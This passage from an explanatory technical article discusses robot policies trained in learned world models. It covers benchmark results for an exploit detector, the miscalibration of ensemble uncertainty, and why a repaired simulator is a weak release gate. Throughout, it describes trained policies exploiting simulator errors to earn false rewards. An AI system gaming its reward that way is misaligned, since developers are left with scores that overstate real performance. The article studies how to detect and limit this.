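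| LIBERO tasks | Original policy | Trained without the detector | Trained with the detector, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The discount slightly lowered success on the Goal tasks. A stronger discount (α = 1) raised it to 66.2%, but the researchers learned this only by testing the policies in LIBERO. Developers with a new task would need real results to choose α.

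On a physical G1 humanoid, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials at putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The policy trained with WoVR succeeded in 29, and the original policy in 27. The three-trial difference between the detector and WoVR could easily be due to chance.

The formula multiplies the reward, which can shrink it but can't make it negative. At α = 0.3, a completely false success still earns 70% of the reward for a true one, while a realistic failure earns nothing. A policy that can find only false successes therefore still earns more reward in training by exploiting the model, which may explain why some tasks need a larger α. MOPO instead subtracts a penalty, which can make an exploit score lower than a realistic failure if the penalty is large enough.

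### Knowing where the errors are but not how large

A penalty needs a good estimate of how large the errors are, and ensembles can be poor at this even when they locate the errors well. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the five-member ensemble of the walking robot's world model against recorded motion. Over 100 steps, the spread of the members' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. But only 4.6% of the true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction in the published model, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread were the right size. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread would be about 17 times too small.

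Singh found several causes. The five members share most of one neural network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The published code also gives every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which pulls the members together at each step while the average drifts away from reality. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the share from 4.6% to 33%. Even for predictions one step ahead, where MOPO's guarantee applies, every ensemble's error was larger than its spread implied.

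A larger λ can correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor grew with the length of the run. Rescaling the spread separately for each length worked for typical errors in the published model but not for the largest ones, and exploitation is likely to involve large errors. The study covers one robot walking in one way, and Singh trained no policies for it, so it doesn't show how much the understated penalty would matter in practice.

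Disagreement is therefore more reliable for deciding where to collect data, as in RENEW, than for deciding how much to subtract from a score. Even then, it misses errors that all the members share. If no recording shows a robot sliding, every member may confidently predict that B will stop.

### Using a repaired simulator as the gate

A repaired simulator may be better for training but still unsuitable for deciding whether to release a policy. Each repair corrects errors that earlier policies exploited, but the next policy trains in a simulator that still contains other errors. Liu and colleagues' second world model no longer rewarded the movement in front of the cube, but a policy trained for a third round might have found another exploit. Nearly every imperfect simulator ranks some policies wrongly, so developers can't expect to fix every error.

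Repairs can also create errors, as they did with Sokoban and the pendulum. Most of Singh's fine-tuned copies of the walking simulator predicted ordinary motion better than the original, but a robot could no longer learn to walk in them. Developers who check only the repaired exploit would miss such damage.

Agreement between simulated and real results is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy after a repair, because the simulator may have learned from those results. WoVR's simulated and measured success rates moved closer together just after its simulator had trained on rollouts of nearly the same policy. This agreement doesn't show how accurate the simulator will be for the policy produced by the next long round of training.

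Each repair also changes what the scores mean, as replacing a gate does, so the developers have to run the policy in service again. Penalised scores are even harder to interpret because they combine performance with familiarity. Suppose a new policy takes a better route and completes 88% of its deliveries both in simulation and on the real floor. If the ensemble disagrees about the unfamiliar route and the penalty is 10 points, the policy scores 78% and ranks below A at 80%, a reversal that the simulator alone would not have produced. For a gate, it would be better to report the ordinary score and the disagreement separately, and to treat high disagreement as a reason for real trials.

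Developers can test each new version of the simulator on policies whose real results they know. A repaired warehouse simulator should give A about 80% and B about 70%. But if the repair data included B's slides, a correct score for B shows only that the repair worked for B. A better test would be another late-braking policy whose real trials the developers had kept out of the repair. The release decision needs similar evidence, from a held-out simulator or from real trials not used in the repair.
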